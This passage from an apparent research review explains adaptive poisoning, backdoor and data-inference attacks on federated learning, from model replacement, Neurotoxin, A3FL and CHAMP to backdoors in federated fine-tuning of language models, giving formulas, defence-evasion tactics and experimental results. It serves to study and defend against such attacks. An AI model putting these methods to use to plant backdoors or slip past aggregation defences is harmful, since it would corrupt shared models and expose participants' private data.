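|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 2.13 | 6.80 | 75.28 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 2.14 | 11.27 | 88.73 |
| MNIST, FLAME | 2.86 | 4.26 | 88.59 |
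| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 34.75 | 45.02 | 90.00 |
| CIFAR-10, norm bound | 34.99 | 90.02 | 90.02 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 8.35 | 70.02 | 53.86 |
| Purchase, FLAME | 12.25 | 22.46 | 28.09 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a model that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time. PoisonedFL reduced the model to random guessing, or near it, in 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method (including plain averaging). In the 40 combinations with a defence, it did more damage than every rival attack in 32, and a rival clearly beat it in two. One of those two was the Purchase dataset with the trimmed mean, where the Fang attack did more damage.

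The attack's weakest result was on Purchase with FLAME, where it raised the error by 15.84 percentage points. FLAME let through 44% of the malicious updates and Multi-Krum only 32%, yet the error under Multi-Krum reached 73.59%. The damage corresponds more closely to the length of the model's total movement. Under Multi-Krum, the attack moved the Purchase model a distance of 254, about ten times as far as any rival attack did. Under FLAME, it moved the model 66, against 26 for the rivals. The share of malicious updates that a defence stops is therefore a poor guide to the protection it gives.

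FLDetector did worst. It identifies malicious clients by their inconsistent updates, so it classified every PoisonedFL client as honest on all five datasets.

On CIFAR-10, the attack still defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME with fewer fake clients, equal to 5% of the honest number. Feedback about update size helped more against some defences than others. A version of the attack that always sent enormous updates did about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and the norm bound.

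### Learning a policy in a simulator

PoisonedFL follows a simple rule that its designers wrote in advance, but an attacker can also use reinforcement learning to find a rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that earns a high total reward. *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, 2021) applied this to poisoning, and *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) developed it further.

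In their formulation, the state is the current global model together with the set of malicious clients that the server has selected. The action is the update that those clients send. A step $\tau$ takes place only in a round $t(\tau)$ when the server selects at least one malicious client, so honest clients may have trained alone for several rounds between two steps. The reward is the rise in the model's error $f$ from one step to the next:

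$$r_\tau = f(w_{t(\tau+1)}) - f(w_{t(\tau)})$$

When the program adds up the rewards, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only $f$ at the end minus $f$ at the start. Damage that honest clients later repair therefore adds nothing to the total. Maximising this total discourages the self-cancellation that Xie and colleagues found, and it allows the policy to accept a poor round now for a better position later.

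Reinforcement learning needs many trials, but an attacker inside a real system gets only one run. Li and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker build a simulator. For the first 100 rounds, the malicious clients watch the global model and send no poisoned updates. They reconstruct rough training examples from the changes between global models, by searching for images that would have produced a change in the same direction. They add a few hundred real images of their own and use the mixture to imitate the honest clients. The attacker then trains its policy in the simulator while the real training continues. It has time to do this because a real server often waits one to ten minutes for its clients' responses, and a simulated round is much quicker.

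The simulator also has to imitate the server, so these attackers know the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the number of clients and the planned number of rounds. This makes them defence-aware as well as state-adaptive.

For large networks, the update has far too many entries for the policy to choose each one. Instead, the policy takes as input only the last hidden layer of the global model and the number of malicious clients in the round, and it outputs three numbers. These set the length of the update, the amount of computation spent searching for a harmful direction, and the balance between doing harm and resembling an honest update.

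In the main experiment on MNIST, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, and the server selected ten clients per round for 1,000 rounds. Under Krum, the model's accuracy fell to about 10% soon after the attack started in round 100. A stronger defence, which limited the length of the updates before taking the median, kept accuracy at around 50% on average. With this defence in place, the server happened to select five malicious clients at once around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack tested. It soon recovered under the rival attacks, including the Fang attack, but the learned policy kept it low by planning ahead.

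The attack still worked with eight malicious clients out of 100 but did little with seven. That threshold may not be exact, since Li and colleagues fixed the random choice of clients in advance and a different draw could move it. The learned policies also varied in quality. Longer training usually improved them, but it was unstable, and the attackers always used the latest policy even when an earlier one was better.

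By observing the shared model, attackers learn its current state and can reconstruct data. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the reconstructed data separately. When the attackers trained the policy on their own images alone, the model's accuracy slowly recovered to 20% after the initial collapse. With the reconstructed images, it stayed below 10%. The reconstruction therefore helped, but most of the damage did not depend on it. Xie and colleagues found that reconstructed data helped the older attacks less. On MNIST with median aggregation, the Fang attack with reconstructed data left the error at 4.71%, practically the same as with no attack. The same attack raised the error to 8.43% when it used real updates from the honest clients.

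Li and colleagues also bounded how much a poor simulator can cost the attacker. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of honest clients, $H$ the number of attack steps, and $\delta$ the largest distance between the attacker's guess at the data and any honest client's real data. The policy that is best in the simulator then falls short of the best possible policy by at most the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,\delta\sqrt{H}$$

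The guarantee weakens when honest clients heavily outnumber malicious ones (the ratio is 4 to 1 in the main experiment), when the attacker's guess is poor, and when honest clients' data differ so much that no single guess fits them all. The proof assumes plain averaging with every client present, and an error function with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks' error functions do not have that shape, so the bound is more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting results.

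These papers don't show whether a learned policy beats PoisonedFL's simple rule, because none of the seven methods Xie and colleagues compared it with uses a learned policy. Li and colleagues suggested combining their method with meta-learning, in which a program is trained on many tasks so that it adapts faster to a new one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since tried this combination in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning*.

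### Stopping at a chosen level

A model's owner will soon notice if it is only guessing, so an attacker who wants to put a competitor at a disadvantage may prefer a model that is somewhat worse than it should be. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called FedSA that steers the global model to an accuracy chosen in advance. FedSA depends on feedback more than the other attacks do, because an attacker could push a model towards ruin without observing it, but has to know its current accuracy to stop at, say, 60%.

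FedSA borrows from control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. The attacker first needs a reference model $\tilde{w}$ with roughly the accuracy it wants, which it can get by stopping training early. In each round, it computes the gap $e_t = \tilde{w} - w_t$ between the reference and the global model it has received, and it chooses its updates so that the gap changes at the rate

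$$\dot{e}_t = -k\,e_t - C$$

If $C = 0$, the gap between the model and the reference shrinks as $e_t = e_0 e^{-kt}$. If a parameter starts 1.0 away from the reference and $k = 0.1$ per round, the gap is 0.37 after ten rounds and 0.05 after thirty. A larger $k$ closes the gap faster but makes the attack easier to notice. If $C$ is not zero, the model settles at a fixed distance $C/k$ from the reference, so the attacker can change its target without making a new reference model.

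To choose an update, the attacker has to know how strongly its updates affect the global model. Pan and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, so it estimates this effect by comparing changes in the global model with changes in its own updates between rounds. The formula also subtracts the honest clients' changes, which the attacker can only estimate.

The experiments used 50 clients, five of them malicious, and nine aggregation rules. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached about 67% accuracy without an attack. When the attacker aimed for 60%, the final accuracy missed the target by 1.3 percentage points on average, and for a target of 50% it missed by 0.8 points. The attacker had less precise control on MNIST, where the average miss was 3.7 points for a target of 50%.

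Pan and colleagues prove that the gap converges as intended, but only if the server's result responds smoothly to the malicious updates. Krum can switch abruptly from one client's update to another's, so the proof does not cover it and the evidence for Krum is experimental. The theorem also concerns parameters rather than accuracy, so an attacker who changes $C$ still has to find out what accuracy the new position gives. Pan and colleagues report that FedSA came up to 5,226 times closer to its target than a rival attack. This ratio is weak evidence, because FedSA's smallest misses were close to zero and three of the four rivals are designed to do as much damage as possible, not to reach a target. The fourth, an earlier attack called FMPA, is designed to reach a chosen accuracy, but several aggregation rules blocked it and left the model's accuracy close to normal.

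In other recent work, attackers use feedback to control how well they hide their manipulation. The attacker in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) estimates from each new global model whether the server included its last update, then adjusts how closely its next update imitates an honest one. *When to Intervene?* (2026) applies state-aware manipulation to federated reinforcement learning, where the clients jointly train a policy. Its attacker interferes only occasionally.

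Clients can also conceal an attack without relying on feedback. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits its attackers to data poisoning. They produce varied, plausible-looking false examples with a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The paper reports that the resulting updates look less anomalous than those of earlier data-poisoning attacks but do more harm.

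## How does feedback help a client to plant a hidden behaviour and keep it there?

A backdoor is harder to achieve than general damage. Xie and colleagues could ruin a model by pushing it far enough in a random direction, but a backdoor needs a particular combination of parameters that gives normal answers on ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer on the trigger. That combination has to get through the averaging and then survive the honest clients' later training, and access to the global model helps the attacker with both.

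### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their method model replacement. The attacker takes the current global model $w_t$ and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The result is a model $X$ that does its normal job about as well as $w_t$ and also contains the backdoor. The attacker then works out which update would turn the next global model into $X$. With $a$ for its weight in the average and $H_t$ for the other clients' combined contribution, the server will compute $w_{t+1} = w_t + a\,\Delta_t^m + H_t$. Setting this equal to $X$ gives

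$$\Delta_t^m = \frac{X - w_t - H_t}{a} \approx \frac{X - w_t}{a}$$

The attacker has to reply before it can know $H_t$, so it leaves that term out.

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with one parameter, currently 2.0, and one client, the attacker, wants it to be 2.5. If the attacker reported its training truthfully, it would send an update of 0.5, which averaging would shrink to 0.05. So it sends 5.0 instead. If the other nine updates average 0.02, they add 0.018 in total, and the parameter becomes 2.518, very close to the target. If they average 0.4, as they might early in training, the parameter becomes 2.86, and the backdoor may or may not work.

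All of this requires seeing the model only once, so a phone that the server selects a single time could do it. Seeing later versions helps an attacker that does not know its own weight. It can start with a modest enlargement, raise it each time it takes part, and test every new global model for the backdoor. The enlargement need not be exact. In a word-prediction experiment where the formula gave a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors also produced high accuracy on the backdoor, and that much larger ones did not break the model.

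A single update of this kind was enough to plant a backdoor, but ordinary data poisoning in a single round failed. Over repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, an attacker who sent such updates from 1% of the clients was as effective as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

### Late in training, and under a size limit

Early in training, all clients are learning the same things, such as common words and basic shapes, so their updates point the same way and add up to a large $H_t$. Near convergence, each client's update mostly reflects the quirks of its own data, and these quirks cancel in the sum. The attacker's update then lands closer to its target, and the following rounds disturb the result less. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points of a 10,000-round run. It disappeared quickly when inserted in the very early rounds, but tended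 to last a long time when inserted after round 1,000.

A client that watches the model can tell roughly when this stage has come, because consecutive global models differ less and less. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), Liu and co-workers also designed an attack that delays its backdoor until honest updates have little effect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes late model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a more powerful attacker.

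A norm bound works against model replacement because dividing by $a$ makes the update so long. If the server shortens every update to a length of at most $\tau$, then $c$ malicious clients can together move the model by at most $c\,a\,\tau$ per round. To cover a distance $D$ they need at least

$$\frac{D}{c\,a\,\tau}$$

rounds. With a bound of 0.5, the attacker in the example needs ten rounds to move the parameter from 2.0 to 2.5, and the honest clients can undo part of its work in each of them.

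Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried such a bound, with some added noise, on a word-prediction model with 1,000 clients in each round. The attack still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much worse at ordinary prediction. The length of the update the attacker needs depends on the backdoor. Teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer verb "tastes" reduced this to 26.7, while the rare ending "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Unusual triggers with common endings are therefore the easiest to fit under a limit.

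### Why backdoors fade

Honest clients do not set out to remove a backdoor, since they do not know about it. They remove it by accident. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain this with a backdoor that depends on a single parameter. In every round after the attacker leaves, there is some chance that the honest clients need that parameter for their own task and move it back. If the chance is $q$ per round, the backdoor survives $r$ rounds with probability

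$$(1-q)^r$$

At $q = 2\%$ it has an even chance of lasting 34 rounds, and at $q = 0.5\%$ an even chance of lasting 138. (A real backdoor is spread over many parameters and weakens gradually.)

The experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of their language model's parameters. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so backdoors with rare trigger sentences lasted longer than those with common ones. In the image classifier, accuracy on the backdoor fell soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produce a backdoored model so close to $w_t$ that most models near it have no backdoor. Honest training first moves the model out of the small region with the backdoor and later, often,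 into another region that has it. A client that tested the model during the dip could wrongly conclude that its attack had failed.

### Choosing parameters that honest clients seldom change

Neurotoxin lowers $q$ by keeping the backdoor out of the parameters that honest clients use most. Most of the length of a combined honest update comes from a small number of parameters. The attacker takes the change between the last two global models, finds the set $S_t$ of parameters that moved most, and leaves those alone while it trains the backdoor into the rest:

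$$S_t = \mathrm{top}_k\,\lvert w_t - w_{t-1} \rvert, \qquad \Delta_{t,i}^m = 0 \ \text{ for every } i \in S_t$$

Here $\mathrm{top}_k$ picks the $k\%$ of entries with the largest values. A small $k$, around 1%, worked best in the experiments, because a larger $k$ left the attacker too little room to build the backdoor.

Like Bhagoji and colleagues' attack, this one uses the last round to predict the next, but it only needs to predict which parameters the honest clients are likely to change a lot, not whether they will raise or lower them.

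In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts. The server drew ten of 8,000 clients per round and limited the length of updates. The attacker controlled one client in each of 80 rounds and then left. The triggers were common phrases that the model learned to complete with an insult about a group of people. Zhang and colleagues counted how many more rounds it took for accuracy on this backdoor to fall below 50%.

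| Length of trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The gain was largest for the single common word, whose embedding honest clients retrain constantly. When 100 clients took part in each round and at most one was malicious, the backdoor lasted 154 rounds instead of 56, although the attacker had sent only 150 of about 300,000 updates.

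Noise added by the server weakened Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack. It cut the lifespan of one Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary version from 17 to 13. The server adds the same amount of noise to every parameter, including those that otherwise change little, where Neurotoxin puts the backdoor. The ordinary backdoor was already in parameters that changed all the time. A server can also apply only the largest entries of the combined update and discard the smaller ones, which Neurotoxin relies on. On the Reddit task, this weakened the attack but did not stop it.

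Even these longer lifespans are short in practice. Training on phones could plausibly run a thousand rounds a day, and at that pace 122 rounds take about three hours. An attacker who wants the backdoor in the finished model would still have to keep renewing it until shortly before training ends.

### Tuning the trigger to the model

In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023; a different Zhang from the one cited above) adapted the trigger instead. They had noticed that a backdoor can work perfectly in the attacker's own copy of the model and still fail in the shared model. One earlier attack, F3BA, reached 100% success on the attacker's copy at once but stayed below 20% on the shared model for the first few rounds, even though the attacker controlled five of 100 clients and there was no defence.

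In A3FL, the trigger is a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker adjusts its pixels whenever the server sends a new global model. If $z$ is the patch, $x \oplus z$ an image with the patch on it and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants, it looks for the patch that minimises

$$\ell(x \oplus z,\, y^*;\, w_t) + \lambda\, \ell(x \oplus z,\, y^*;\, w'_t)$$

The first term measures how badly the patch fails on the current global model. The second measures the same failure on $w'_t$, a copy of the global model that the attacker has trained to give correct answers despite the patch. The attacker cannot predict what the honest clients and the server's defence will do, so it prepares for a worse case, in which the server knows the trigger and tries to remove it. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

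On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten per round and a limit on the length of updates, one malicious client using A3FL reached a success rate of 99.75%. Four rival attacks, including Neurotoxin, reached at most 13.9%. All the attacks ran late in training, from round 1,900 to round 2,000. When Zhang and colleagues moved them to the first 100 rounds and gave the attacker only one or two clients, every attack did worse, as one would expect from model replacement. An A3FL backdoor planted late in training with five clients still worked on more than 80% of images 1,000 rounds after the attacker had left, while the rival backdoors soon fell below 50%.

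An optimised patch might partly fool even an unpoisoned model, so some of this success may not come from the attacker's updates. But a run with Krum suggests that the updates do matter, because the success rate rose quickly to 100% once Krum had picked a malicious client's update.

The hostile model contributed less than its prominence in the method suggests. Under plain averaging with 20 malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate 1,000 rounds after the attack was 84.65% with the second term in the formula and 69.01% without it. After 500 rounds, the gap was only about four percentage points. Most of the backdoor's durability in that test came from the rest of the method, which includes fitting the patch to the global model the attacker had just received.

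### Checking whether the backdoor got in

Neurotoxin and A3FL use the shared model to decide what to plant and where. The attack in *Stealth by Conformity*, by McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, uses it to find out whether the last attempt succeeded. They call it CHAMP, short for Chameleon Poisoning. (Dai and co-workers' older Chameleon attack, which the 2025 survey lists among methods for making backdoors last, is a separate one.)

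Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already trained malicious models both to contain a backdoor and to look normal, but their attacker had to know how the server recognised abnormal updates. CHAMP's attacker balances the same two goals by trial and error, without knowing the server's aggregation rule.

After each round the attacker estimates whether the new global model contains its backdoor. For comparison, it trains a few small models of its own, some with the backdoor and some without, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on images with the trigger. It then applies the classifier to the global model's outputs. The result, $v_t$, is the share of trigger images on which the global model behaves like a backdoored one. From the average over the last $k$ rounds, the attacker sets a weight

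$$\alpha_t = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} v_i$$

and trains its next model to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha_t\, \ell_{\text{distance}}$$

where the second term grows with the distance from the last global model. If the recent tests averaged 0.2, then $\alpha_t = 0.8$, and the attacker concentrates on staying close to that model. If they averaged 0.9, $\alpha_t$ drops to 0.1, and nearly all the effort goes into the backdoor.

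The attacker could more simply count how many trigger images the global model mislabels. McGaughey and colleagues tried this, and it got updates accepted quickly. But the count stayed low for a while after the server began accepting them, so the attacker kept disguising its updates when it could have made them more aggressive. The classifier uses the model's full outputs, which shift before the predicted label changes.

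The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious. All ten took part in every round and drew their data from the same distribution, so the attacker saw every global model and had a fair idea of what honest training looks like. These conditions are close to ideal for an attacker that watches the shared model, and unlike those of training on phones. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square. The table gives the percentage of images with the trigger that the final CIFAR-10 model labelled as the attacker wanted.

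| Rule | What the server does | Ordinary data poisoning | CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Keeps one update | 3.1 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages three updates | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Bulyan | Selects updates as Multi-Krum does, then takes a trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.1 |
| AlignIns | Keeps updates whose direction fits the previous global model | 2.5 | 33.6 |
| Robust learning rate | Reverses the step for parameters on which clients disagree | 26.2 | 97.4 |
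| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter | 23.1 | 37.4 |
| RFA | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to suspected sybils | 47.0 | 47.5 |

Without any defence, ordinary poisoning reached 50.6%. RFA and FoolsGold had hardly reduced that figure, so CHAMP had little to gain against them.

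The right-hand column somewhat overstates the attack's success. McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring distance and chose among them separately for each rule, which an attacker who does not know the rule could not do. The choice matters a great deal, since success against Krum stayed at 2.5% with a measure based on direction alone. The Huber loss, another of the three, worked reasonably well across the rules. It matched the column's figures for Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan and reached 75.1% against the robust learning rate, but did worse than ordinary poisoning against FoolsGold. The ordinary attack also has no distance term, so the gap between the columns reflects the combined effect of camouflage and feedback.

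### Why some rules give clearer feedback than others

Krum either takes the attacker's update whole or leaves it out. If Krum takes it, the next global model is the attacker's own model, including the backdoor, and the attacker's test result is unmistakable. The median is calculated separately for each parameter. Suppose two honest clients send (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3), and the attacker sends (0.4, 0.9). The median is (0.4, 0.3), with the first value from the attacker and the second from an honest client. If the backdoor needs both values, it does not work, even though the server has adopted half of the update. The attacker then gets a weak test result and cannot tell whether to hide better or push harder. McGaughey and colleagues give this as the reason CHAMP gained so little against the median and the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, it did slightly worse than ordinary poisoning against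 both.

An attacker whose update is selected also has more influence than it would under plain averaging. In a plain average of ten clients, the attacker has a weight of one tenth. If Multi-Krum keeps three updates and the attacker's is among them, its weight rises to one third, and under Krum, which keeps only one, it rises to one. This would explain how CHAMP could do better against these defences than ordinary poisoning did against no defence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in 2018. An attacker facing Krum does not need to enlarge its update and only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one. Even without a successful attack, Krum's CIFAR-10 model was only 48% accurate on ordinary images, against 62% with plain averaging.

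Two results in the table do not fit the explanation. The robust learning rate failed almost completely even though it works parameter by parameter, while AlignIns, which selects whole updates, limited CHAMP to a 33.6% success rate. AlignIns also failed on Fashion-MNIST, where CHAMP's success rate was 98.4%. Whole-update selection seems to make feedback clearer, but it does not alone determine whether the attack succeeds.

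### Backdoors in language models that clients fine-tune together

Much of the research in 2026 has moved from image classifiers to large language models. The clients usually leave the model's original parameters fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = AB$, to a large matrix of the model's parameters. For Llama-2-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, one such adapter has about 16.8 million. The server averages the clients' adapters and sends the result back, so a client can follow the adapter from round to round as it would a whole model.

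An attacker may not need to follow the shared model to plant a backdoor. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) planted backdoors without any malicious clients. They assumed that someone had added poisoned examples to public or crowd-sourced text, which ten honest clients then used to train question-answering models. When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread over all clients, the backdoor worked on 93% to more than 99% of questions containing the trigger. With 2% poisoned, it still worked on over 70%. Concentrating the poisoned examples in fewer clients was far less effective. At the same 10% rate, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when only one client held any, and over 60% when four did. Krum kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned examples.

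Zhao and colleagues also tracked how strongly the backdoor showed in the combined updates. This signal rose quickly early in training, peaked, and then faded, because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on the poisoned examples, so they change it little. From then on, the affected clients' updates look much like those of other clients. A malicious client that keeps poisoning its data in the ordinary way should therefore be easiest to spot at the start.

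*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious clients, up to four in ten, who trained on poisoned data and enlarged their updates by a fifth. One backdoor was meant to make Llama-2 write negatively about a subject when a trigger appeared. Under plain averaging, it worked on 44% to 92% of prompts with the trigger, depending on the kind of trigger, and on at most 3% of prompts without it. The FLAME defence barely helped. Another backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. The result was more a general loss of safety training than a hidden behaviour, because the model complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it.

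Chen and colleagues propose a defence that looks for clients whose updates are too similar, since malicious clients share a goal while honest ones have varied data. It cut the attack's success rate on the negative-writing task to zero for Llama-2. But the attackers in these tests followed a fixed plan instead of reacting to the global model. A lone adaptive client like CHAMP's would have no other malicious clients whose updates could match its own.

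*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which feedback has a clearer role. Many servers average and check the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, without checking their product. If a client makes the entries of each matrix 10% larger, neither looks unusual, but the product is 21% larger. The attacker chooses changes to $A$ and $B$ that stay within the normal range for each matrix while their product pushes the model in a harmful direction, and repeats small pushes over many rounds. The server broadcasts the averaged matrices each round, so every client can see what a typical $A$ and $B$ look like. For Llama-13B, the attack lowered a score of overlap with reference answers from 0.83 to 0.71 while the text stayed fluent. The attack makes answers worse or biased without a trigger, so it shows how a client could hide an update but not how long a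 backdoor planted that way would last.

Two studies of ordinary, non-federated fine-tuning found different results on how well backdoors survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), by contrast, one backdoor in BERT, an older and smaller language model, still worked 99.7% of the time after clean training with LoRA, and a modified form of LoRA reduced that to 7.5%. LoRA's small adapters may not affect the parameters that hold the backdoor. In federated fine-tuning, the backdoor would be in the adapter itself, which honest clients retrain every round, so the backdoor should be easier to overwrite.

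The 2025 study also presents P-Trojan, a backdoor designed to last. The attacker picks trigger words that make learning the backdoor change the model in a similar direction to learning the clean task, so that later honest training strengthens the backdoor. This resembles A3FL, except that P-Trojan's attacker loses access once the model is released and has to allow for all later training in advance. A client in federated training could choose the trigger again each time it receives a new global model.

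## What else can a watching client gain: other people's data, or a private advantage?

Some clients want to know what is in the other clients' data and have no wish to spoil the model. Others want a better model than their competitors have, and may damage the shared one to gain that advantage.

In *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) distinguish honest-but-curious clients from malicious ones, and write that the malicious clients' sabotage "does not directly infringe on privacy". But a client can also send false updates to learn about other clients' data. In passive inference, a client trains normally and infers what it can from the intermediate models. In active inference, it alters its updates so that the honest clients' later training reveals more.

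### Learning by watching

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, by Melis, Song and colleagues, explored both kinds in 2018. The simplest leak comes from word embeddings, because an observer can see which ones the others' training has changed and so which words their text contains. The same leak occurs in a model that has embeddings for places instead of words. Melis and colleagues trained one on the check-ins of 15,548 New Yorkers, with two participants who updated the shared model after every batch of data. The attacker took a person's list of places and looked for a batch in which the embeddings of all those places had changed. With batches of 100 people, 99% of the people the attacker identified really were in the other participant's data, and the attacker missed nobody. With batches of 2,000, that share fell to 62%, because a large batch covers so many places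 that other people's lists fit too.

Other properties need a classifier. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether another client's photos show people with glasses. It collects its own photos of people with and without glasses. Whenever it receives a new global model, it calculates the updates that each kind of photo would produce and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then subtracts its own contribution from the model's latest change and runs the classifier on the rest. Melis and colleagues scored such classifiers by AUC, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With two participants and a model that was learning to recognise gender, the attack scored 0.94 for eyeglasses and 1.0 for sunglasses.

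A client that sees the shared model throughout training can also tell when a particular kind of data was added. In one run, two participants trained for 250 rounds, and then a third joined with photos of one particular person. The attacker's score for that person jumped from about 0 to almost 1. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell when the photos were added, and that timing can reveal which participant supplied them.

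A watching client can infer less about the others' data when more clients take part. When each participant contributed one batch per round, the AUC for inferring two properties of face photos was still around 0.8 with 12 participants and then declined, although some people who wrote restaurant and shop reviews remained recognisable among 30 participants. Federated averaging also reveals less, because each client merges many batches before it reports. Melis and colleagues tested it with three and five participants, one of whom had a collection in which 80% of the photos showed the same person. The attack detected two of the people they tried and failed to detect two others.

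### Making honest clients reveal more

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, had already described an active attack. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and another judges them, so that the first learns to make convincing ones. Here the shared model serves as the judge. The attacker wants to see what another participant's class $a$ looks like, say the face of a person whose photos only that participant has. It trains a generator $g$, which turns random numbers $z$ into images, to minimise

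$$\ell(g(z),\, a;\, w_t)$$

which is the shared model's error when the correct answer is supposed to be $a$. As the shared model gets better at recognising $a$, the generator's images improve.

A client that only generated images of $a$ would be a passive observer. An active attacker also labels those images as a different, invented class and trains on them. The shared model then starts to confuse $a$ with the invented class. The victim's next round of training has to separate the two, which puts finer details of the real images into the model.

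Hitaj and colleagues compared the attack with and without this step on handwritten digits. After 50 passes through each participant's data, the false class made the images sharper, though the researchers judged this by eye. In a larger test, each of 40 honest participants held photos of one person, and the attacker, who had no data, produced a recognisable face. Noise meant to hide individual photos stopped the attack only when there was so much of it that the shared model could not learn either.

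Their experiments don't support the broad conclusion that federated learning is "fundamentally broken", because the participants took turns to change the model, so nobody's update was averaged with anyone else's. Melis and colleagues made the more basic objection that the generator draws a typical member of a class, not a photo from the training data. If the class is one person's face, the two look alike. When they ran a GAN against a model that recognises gender, the GAN drew a generic female face, which doesn't reveal which women were in the data. The false-class step also requires one participant to own all the examples of a class, and Melis and colleagues knew of no real system where that was so.

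Their own active attack avoids this requirement. The attacker attaches a second output to its copy of the shared model and trains the copy on two tasks at once, the official one and the recognition of the property it is after:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{official}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{property}}$$

The attacker's update makes the shared model separate data with the property more sharply from data without it in its representations. Honest clients' updates then also differ more depending on whether their data has the property, so the classifier can tell them apart more easily. (The paper's formula attaches $\alpha$ to the official task, but its experiments treat $\alpha = 0$ as the passive attack, so the weights must be the other way round.) The attack's score rose with $\alpha$ when the attacker was looking for one person whose photos made up half of a single batch. This test had only two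 participants, so it does not show whether the attacker would still have influence if its updates were averaged with those of many others.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr published an active attack in 2019 that depends on feedback more directly. The attacker has a record $z$, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether another client is training on it. It sends an update that makes the model worse on that record:

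$$\Delta_t^m = +\gamma\,\nabla \ell(w_t; z)$$

The plus sign reverses ordinary training, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. The attacker then waits for the next global models and measures the error on $z$ again. If a client holds the record, its training will reduce the raised error sharply. Suppose the attacker raises the error from 0.2 to 2.0. If the error is back to 0.3 a round later, someone probably has the record, but if it is still 1.5, probably no one does. Honest training on similar patients will also lower the error somewhat, so the attacker needs to compare $z$ with records that it knows nobody holds. An attacker that saw only the finished model could not use this method, because it depends on measuring how quickly the other clients bring the error back down.

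### Preparing the model to memorise a secret

In all these attacks, the attacker learns about a record it already has, or about a class or property in general. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, try to extract a specific secret that the attacker has never seen, such as a US Social Security number in another client's text. The attacker knows the words before the number and its format, but not the digits.

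A language model gives every possible continuation a probability. Its error on a continuation $s$ after the text $x$ is $\ell(s \mid x) = -\log P(s \mid x)$, so a low error means a high probability. The attacker fills in the form with random numbers $s'$ and trains its copy to make them less likely. Meanwhile the honest client, through ordinary training, makes the true number $s$ more likely. If the two clients have weights $a_h$ and $a_m$ in the average, their combined effect is roughly to minimise

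$$a_h\,\ell(s \mid x) - a_m\,\alpha \sum_{s'} \ell(s' \mid x)$$

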